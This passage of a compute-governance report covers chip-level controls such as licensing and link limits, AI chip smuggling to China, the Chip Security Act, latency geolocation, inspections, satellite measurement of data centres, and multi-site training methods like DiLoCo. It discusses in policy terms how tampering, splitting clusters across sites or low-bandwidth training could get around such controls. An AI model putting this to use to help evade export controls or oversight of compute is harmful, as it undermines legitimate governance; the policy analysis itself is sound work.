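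The draft rule of March 2026 reportedly relied on software that buyers would agree to run but might be able to remove. O'Gara and colleagues see the same weakness in the programs operators already use to manage clusters. These programs can show how a cluster is connected, which is useful if the operator is honest, but it is unclear whether they could enforce a limit on an operator who wanted to avoid it. A list of permitted chips stored in protected hardware would be harder to change.

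Data centres could also limit their cables and switches without waiting for new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that such a limit would take less than a year to develop. Inspectors would have to keep inspecting the building, because an operator could replace the cables after they left.

A permanent list makes repairs difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the operator has to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an "adjustable cap" as an alternative. Each chip would have a secure identity and a maximum number of chips it could link to, which a trusted body such as a regulator could raise or lower. This would make repairs easier and let the limit change with technology, but it would also give someone outside the data centre continuing control over the chips.

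The biggest technical doubt is whether the hardware limit would still work against training methods that exchange far less data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research that reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100, which would cut the 200-second wait in the example to about two seconds.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing limits how much work a chip may do, whatever it is connected to. It is "offline" because the chip does not need an internet connection. Its owner can receive a licence by email, for instance, and load it by hand. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version:

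1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator issues a small signed file with a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence is meant for it. It also rejects any serial number that is not higher than the last one, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
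4. The chip counts down the cycles as it works and halts at zero until it receives another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence is for 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in a little over six days. Training a model the size of GPT-5 takes about 38 days on 50,000 H100s, which would require about six licences per chip, or roughly 300,000 in all. A regulator could stop the run partway through by refusing to issue the next batch of licences.

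The halt could be less drastic. In RAND's version, a chip without a licence would fall back to 1% of its normal performance.

Licensing stops small-scale smuggling better than a fixed set does. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could have used a smuggled set of that size, because it did not need to link more chips. With licensing, smuggled chips would stop working within about a week unless someone lied to the regulator to get new licences.

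But clock cycles do not show what a chip is doing. Fifty thousand chips use up their licences at the same rate whether they are training one frontier model or answering customers' questions. A regulator who wanted to prevent only the training would need information from other sources, such as inspections or reports from the owner. A fixed set avoids this problem because it makes the training impractical, so the regulator does not need to monitor how the chips are used.

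### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which one device could enforce many rules. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

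The second processor could enforce a licence or a limit on links. It could also attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result of a training run, recording how much computation it took. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation used for the finished model, even if the developer split the work among many sites. A fixed set of chips cannot do this, because it has no record of work that other chips do elsewhere.

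*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several places for the monitoring equipment, including the AI chip, its memory and its network card. The network card handles the data that each chip exchanges with other servers, so it is a good place to monitor a large training run. Its design is also typically simpler than a main processor's, which leaves fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

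Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically possible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Nobody has yet published how much the device would slow a chip down by checking everything that goes in and out.

### What exists and what remains on paper

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or control AI, using research published up to April 2026. He rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it has no clear path to a product.

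| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a data centre's own network | near-term | ordinary cables and switches |
| Link limits built into chips, including the fixed set | speculative | fast NVLink groups, but no enforced limit on joining them |
| Licences enforced by the chip | requires R&D | firmware checks on the H100 |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | requires R&D | open designs for security processors |

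The low rating for the fixed set seems a little harsh, since the proposals describe a fairly definite design and the H100 already has some of the parts. But Ansari found no quantitative study of what connection speed outside the set would prevent frontier training while still allowing ordinary scientific and business computing. This is a serious gap, because manufacturers need that number to know what to build.

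Offline licensing is closer to existing products. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its server processors through its On Demand service. Petrie argued in April 2024 that the H100 probably had the security features needed for a basic version of offline licensing. He thought engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and add the system to new and existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari described hardware-enforced licensing as still in the research stage.

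More recent work consists mainly of designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits across a chip, each controlling something the chip needs to function, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each circuit would have about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for good protection against physical attacks.

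*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) proposes slowing a chip by degrees. It argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it would also stop unrelated work on the same machines. Slowing the chip could make mistakes less harmful to an honest owner, but a regulator would still need a reliable way to decide when to do it.

### Development time and chips already sold

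Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop strong controls of this kind. The new chips would then take four years to become common enough to matter. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making many more chips of its own, which an American requirement would not affect.

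Companies have also sold millions of AI chips without a fixed set of other chips they can link to. Petrie proposes adding licensing to these chips through a firmware update. Governments could require the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. The chip could then produce a signed report proving that its owner had installed the update and could no longer restore the old version.

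That would probably work for Microsoft or a large operator in Malaysia, because they want Nvidia's next generation of chips. It would do little about chips smugglers already have, since smugglers have no reason to install the update. Those chips will lose value as newer ones replace them, but the Chinese military's continuing demand for A100s suggests this will happen slowly.

### Security flaws and tampering

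Any circuit that can disable a chip can also fail or give an attacker a new target. A flaw in the circuit could stop a legitimate owner's chips, and someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. Proponents reply that engineers already test many other essential parts of a chip for such flaws, and that a licence could require signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough.

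Such a system can easily go wrong. In 2021 Nvidia limited some graphics cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it on others. Petrie thinks offline licensing would be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of job it is running. But he warns that a single flawed firmware release could let some owners avoid the limit indefinitely.

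Physical tampering is harder to rule out. CNAS notes that the security features on today's AI chips are not designed to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to them. A government that controls a data centre has plenty of time and can employ specialists.

Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, tampering only has to cost more than obeying the rules. A government might be able to defeat one chip in a laboratory, but repeating that delicate work on thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the damage. This is a good argument for licensing, where every chip has its own lock, but a weaker one for fixed sets, where O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass data between many otherwise intact sets.

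### The fear of a remote off switch

Buyers also worry that the United States could use these controls against them. A country that had built its hospitals, banks or armed forces around American chips might find them switched off during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this objection political and thinks better engineering cannot remove it.

CNAS replies that offline licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will, and says it does not support such an ability. A licence would expire on a schedule known to the owner in advance. But the difference is small if licences last six days, because a regulator could stop every chip in a country within a week by not renewing them. Longer licences would reassure buyers, but they would also let smugglers use stolen chips for longer.

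Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain decisions. This would protect a buyer from the US government acting alone, if the buyer trusted the other governments. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The fixed set addresses this fear better than either licensing or the adjustable cap. Once the manufacturer has stored the list, the chips need no further permission from anyone. The buyer knows on the day of purchase what the machines can do, and they will do the same in ten years. However, regulators cannot relax the limit for a trustworthy buyer or tighten it when training methods change.

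### China's complaints and Nvidia's reply

China has already accused Nvidia of selling chips with hidden controls. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back-door" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had such features.

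In a blog post that August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had kill switches or back doors. He argued that they should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to read private communications. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the project failed.

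CNAS also discusses the Clipper chip, but as an example of bad design, and contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software without giving officials access to the owner's data. A fixed set would not have to report anything about its owner's work, and the seller would advertise the limit. Comparing a fixed set to a secret back door is therefore unfair, though the comparison is more reasonable for a licence that a foreign government can withhold.

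Openness would probably not satisfy Beijing, which has been holding back even ordinary H200s. A chip with an American limit would give Chinese officials another argument for buying from Huawei. Nvidia has a commercial reason to avoid giving them that argument, since foreign customers may distrust all its products if they believe some contain an off switch.

### Why anyone would buy a limited chip

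Few customers would choose a limited chip over an ordinary one at the same price, so proponents want governments to offer incentives. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department make export licences easier to get for chips with approved security features. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly suggests certifying chips that enforce export conditions, and gives fixed sets and offline licensing as examples.

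The offer is attractive only to buyers who would otherwise have trouble getting chips. In 2024, CNAS had countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam in mind. The UAE's approved buyers no longer need a licence for ordinary chips, so Washington has little left to offer them. Malaysian and Indonesian companies now need a licence, and a local cloud company with no plans to train a frontier model might accept sets of 256 chips if that meant quick approval.

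## Checking where chips are and what has been built

A limit on cluster size works only if someone can count the chips. BIS can inspect only a few sites, but two other methods could help. A chip's reply to a signal within a few milliseconds can show roughly where the chip is, and researchers can use satellite images to estimate how many chips a large site holds.

In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on every advanced chip sent abroad, mainly because smugglers had taken so many to China.

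### How many chips smugglers have moved

There is now a good deal of evidence that Nvidia's AI chips have been smuggled to China. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of this, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative reports of diverted or missing chips, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself.

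Authorities and journalists presumably miss many shipments, so the true total is probably higher than the documented cases show. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases support the bottom of that range, and the higher figures depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the H100's original price of $34,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips, though servers also contain other expensive parts. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because some of the servers may have held no restricted chips and two countries can record the same shipment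 differently.

The *Financial Times* found that sellers in China had sold $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge.

This is far more than experts expected. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) roughly estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and that a determined effort could later bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range averages almost 100,000 H100-equivalents a year from 2023 to 2025.

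These estimates don't measure how many smuggled chips share a building. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were in one place, they would be more than enough for a frontier training run, but the *Financial Times* found many middlemen and data-centre operators, which suggests that the chips have many different owners.

### The main prosecutions

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes a fifth prosecution.

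In one of the largest cases, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). He could receive up to 20 years in prison (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In another case, involving the server maker Super Micro, a broker has pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

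$974 million would buy about 29,000 chips at $34,000 each. That is 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate if they were all H100s, or 11% if they were all newer chips two and a half times as fast. Prosecutions have probably covered only a small part of the trade.

The best argument for checking chips after delivery comes from Faisal's four cases, in all of which American suppliers sold the chips legally and the chips were diverted later. Checks at the first sale might not have caught this, though US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks too (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

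### Timing a chip's reply

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The server then measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

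200 kilometres per millisecond × 4 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres

Hainan Island, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so this chip cannot be in China.

Detours in the cables, busy switches and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all make the chip seem farther away than it is, and nothing makes it seem nearer. Relaying the messages through a computer in Johor wouldn't help a smuggler, because the messages would still have to travel to the chip and back. But the check fails if someone extracts the secret key, so it needs the same kind of protected hardware as a fixed set.

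A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, in southern China, or it could be in Johor on a bad connection. It is also hard to confirm which country a chip is in when the server is near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds.

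The result is a rough position, usually accurate enough to identify the country. It can't show whether two chips are in the same building, let alone on the same network. Ten thousand verified chips in Malaysia could be one cluster or 500 small ones, and a company in Beijing could be renting any of them. The method would work better for enforcing a limit on each country's total, such as the Diffusion Rule's quotas, than a limit on individual clusters.

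Much of the technology already exists. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says working prototypes run on H100s.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips are in, but would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An honest company could use the tool to find missing servers, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would not.

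### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025 (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main requirements:

- **Within one year of enactment**, the commerce secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. As far as practicable, it must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted a chip.
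- **Within the same year**, the secretary must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it may legally be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.
- **Within two years**, the secretary must assess stronger mechanisms, and then has up to two more years in which to require them.

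If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first requirements could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

The committee defines a mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security, including on-site audits. This flexibility helps at sites kept off the internet for security reasons, where a chip cannot respond to an outside server, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. But the options also include statements by companies, according to Newsroom America. If the Commerce Department accepted those statements alone, the Act would add little to the certificates that exporters already collect.

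Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, so some visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman also criticises the original bill for allowing only 180 days for the first two steps. Another weakness is that the text allows the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user but does not require it to. Inspectors would struggle to find missing chips without such a record.

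The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations also want the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The fund replies that nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it.

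In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, gave a different account of Nvidia's view, saying its representatives had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, Newsroom America reports.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is limited evidence. But his account fits Nvidia's statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software for this purpose is "technically feasible to develop". Independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available.

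The industry's argument about scale is stronger. If there were 5 million controlled chips abroad and one in a thousand failed a monthly check for some harmless reason, there would be 5,000 false alarms a month, far more than BIS could investigate. Starting with Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries that BIS already considers risky would keep the number manageable and provide the missing test.

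The Act is in the annual defence bill, which was still awaiting final votes in both chambers on December 9, according to Techkoll. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, similar to offline licensing.

### How many inspections BIS can make

Inspectors can learn how the chips are linked and sometimes who is using them, which a signal cannot reveal. They can also find chips that nobody has plugged in, like those that visitors saw in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia.

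However, BIS makes few visits. CNAS reports that BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021. Nine in ten took place after delivery, and the rest were done to vet buyers before BIS granted a licence. BIS also needs the Chinese government's agreement to make visits in China.

CNAS suggested a register of exported chips and random inspections of single chips. The number of inspections depends on how many chips there are and how large a loss BIS wants to detect:

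inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

With a million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, 229 random inspections give a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. To have that chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year. More chips or a smaller loss would require many more:

| Controlled chips abroad | Inspections a year to detect 10,000 missing | Inspections a year to detect 2,048 missing (the size of DeepSeek's cluster for V3) |
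|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 460 | 2,200 |
| 5 million | 2,300 | 11,200 |
| 10 million | 4,600 | 22,500 |

CNAS estimated that about a million controlled chips were abroad in 2023. There must be far more now, so 1,000 checks a year would no longer be enough even for the larger loss. Most of those checks could not go to AI chips, because BIS also has to watch many other goods.

To save money, CNAS proposed that owners mail the selected chips to the nearest of about 30 American trade offices. It estimated that this would cost about $11 million a year and allow up to 30,000 inspections. Mailing chips may be less practical now, because removing one from a modern liquid-cooled rack means taking a whole tray of chips out of service. A site visit costs more but can cover thousands of chips.

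The $11 million was about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget, which implies a total of roughly $220 million. The goods in Faisal's four cases were worth more than four times as much. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) makes a similar comparison.

### What BIS asks exporters to confirm

With so few inspectors, BIS relies on exporters to check their customers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists eleven warning signs and seven precautions. Some warning signs concern the customer, such as an unknown delivery address or a first purchase of advanced chips after the controls began in October 2022.

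Another concerns the building. BIS treats it as a red flag if a data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the chips. It advises exporters to get a written statement from the data centre on two points:

- The buyer has permission to operate there.
- The site has the infrastructure for the type of server in the order.

BIS also recommends that suppliers visit the data centre or have independent, certified auditors confirm the statement.

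Comparing a chip order with the electricity and cooling available at its destination is a sensible check because both are hard to fake. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 2,000 of them need almost 3 megawatts. If the building has a half-megawatt connection, most of the chips must be going somewhere else.

The same arithmetic helps explain the 10-megawatt level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s, roughly enough to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's within nine months. The same power could run GB300s equivalent to almost 13,000 H100s.

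The check works less well against a real data centre with plenty of power, because its owner can sign a truthful statement and move the chips later. The signed statement may not protect the exporter either. Morgan Lewis warns that standard certificates cannot by themselves outweigh signs of a violation.

### Measuring a data centre from above

A large data centre is hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips turns into heat, so a site with 100 megawatts of servers has to release about 100 megawatts into the air or water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images:

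- **Cooling equipment**, usually rows of boxes or towers with large fans, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators**, typically a line of diesel units.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In China it is often inside a building, but the cables are still visible.

Epoch AI's researchers estimate the power available to a building's computers by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. They multiply the number of units by the estimated capacity of each, then divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matches the capacity stated in a permit.

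Most estimates are less precise. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers first studied a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

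Other researchers may find the work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Satellites can observe places that American inspectors cannot enter. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They ruled out one of its three zones because the buildings there, though similar in appearance to the others, had too few cooling towers for AI servers. That left four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

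The images also showed which buildings were running. Water vapour was rising from a cooling tower, and some fans had coloured smears. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a smear means the fan was turning. Only one of the four buildings showed no sign of operation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of the racks were full and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The chip estimate is much less certain than the power figure, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

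At the central estimate, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, if Huawei can link all the chips well enough. In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times the estimate for this site.

Researchers could also use the images to spot the site about 20 months before its first building was running. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, and the building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects another building, already under construction, to open in early 2028.

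### Which clusters satellites miss

In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centres, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The fifth largest by power was in Johor, at 473 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. The researchers began with the largest American sites and are still adding others, so a site missing from the database is not necessarily secret.

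Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Such sites are harder to find than to measure. Epoch AI could assess the first building at Horinger, which uses only about 42 megawatts, once it knew where to look.

A site below 100 megawatts can be very powerful. This table uses two ratios of computing power to electricity, about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt from the earlier estimate for Colossus 2 and about 476 from Horinger:

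| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Power with chips like those at Colossus 2 | Power with Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for renting to Chinese companies | 758 | 0.7 megawatts | 1.6 megawatts |
| Run the size of GPT-5's within nine months | 7,000 | 6 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
| Run the size of Grok 4's within nine months | 54,000 | 47 megawatts | 113 megawatts |
| Run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 within nine months | 270,000 | 233 megawatts | 567 megawatts |

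A single site that could train a frontier model would probably be visible from above, especially if it used Huawei's less efficient chips. But a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips big enough to train Grok 4 could escape notice, and satellite images could not be used to enforce the 758-chip rental threshold.

Some large buildings are also hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

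Images also don't show whether buildings are networked together or who uses the chips inside. Epoch AI normally treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. It often can't tell which company is using the chips. A government trying to enforce a limit would need inspectors or company records to find out both.

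Satellite images are most useful for checking what companies report. If exporters' records show 20,000 H100s going to a site in Johor, the site should have cooling for nearly 30 megawatts. If the images show cooling for only 5 megawatts, BIS has a good reason to send one of its few inspectors there.

A developer who wanted to avoid attention could divide 270,000 H100-equivalents among six sites far apart. With chips like those at Colossus 2, each site would need only about 39 megawatts, but the developer would have to train one model across all six over links much slower than those within a single site.

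## Training one model across several sites

Limiting the size of each site does little to stop a rich developer from training a frontier model, because the developer can connect several large sites with optical fibre and lose only a few per cent of training speed. Groups that pool chips over the ordinary internet are far behind, and the largest model they had openly trained by March 2026 took less than 1% of the computation used to train GPT-5.

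### How sites can train together without constant contact

In ordinary data parallelism, machines exchange gradients after every batch of text, which takes far too long over a slow connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training DeepSeek's V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

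In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in which the sites exchange data much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
4. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model and sends the result back to every site.

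Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. One site lowers it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the changes from previous rounds, which produced better models than plain averaging.

According to Epoch AI, sites using DiLoCo could train independently for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. They would then exchange data as little as one five-hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step.

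The first version of DiLoCo sent the whole model at once, which required a fast connection for a short time. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and sends them at different times while the chips keep working. But all the sites still have to advance together, so one broken or slow site can hold up the rest.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their system, a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken chips.

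Google DeepMind also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over similar connections. In a comparison of finished models, those trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for conventional training.

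These connections are slower than the limit of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second in BIS's example of a fixed set, so that limit may be too high to stop this kind of training. However, the models tested were small, and nobody has published a test of the method at frontier scale. One of the larger comparisons used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,200 times less than GPT-5.

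### The largest models trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did, and about 17 contributed at a time on average. Each participant sent only the largest changes to the model, in heavily rounded form, and saved the rest for later rounds. This cut the data in each exchange by a factor of more than 146.

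The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained on conventional clusters. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
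| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 | one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than the two conventional models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which involves choosing a sensible ending to a passage. Lidin and colleagues think differences in the training text explain most of this. The result is impressive for a group without a data centre of its own, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and a run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 would take about 5,000 times as much.

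In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less than a third of what was needed to train GPT-5. Paying contributors could attract more computing power, as it did for Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing.

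Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because many machines can attempt problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only their answers. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, they need to keep less of it in one place.

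### How much efficiency is lost

Chips now spend fairly little time waiting for data. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%.

The copies also diverge while they train separately, which makes the averaged update less useful. Using a 2025 study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI calculates that dividing a run among eight sites is like losing a third of the computing power. By simple extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run at one site.

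The newer evidence is more favourable for small numbers of sites. Douillard and colleagues found hardly any loss of quality with eight groups, and they report that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. The sixfold figure for 10,000 sites is much less certain because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

### How companies join their largest data centres

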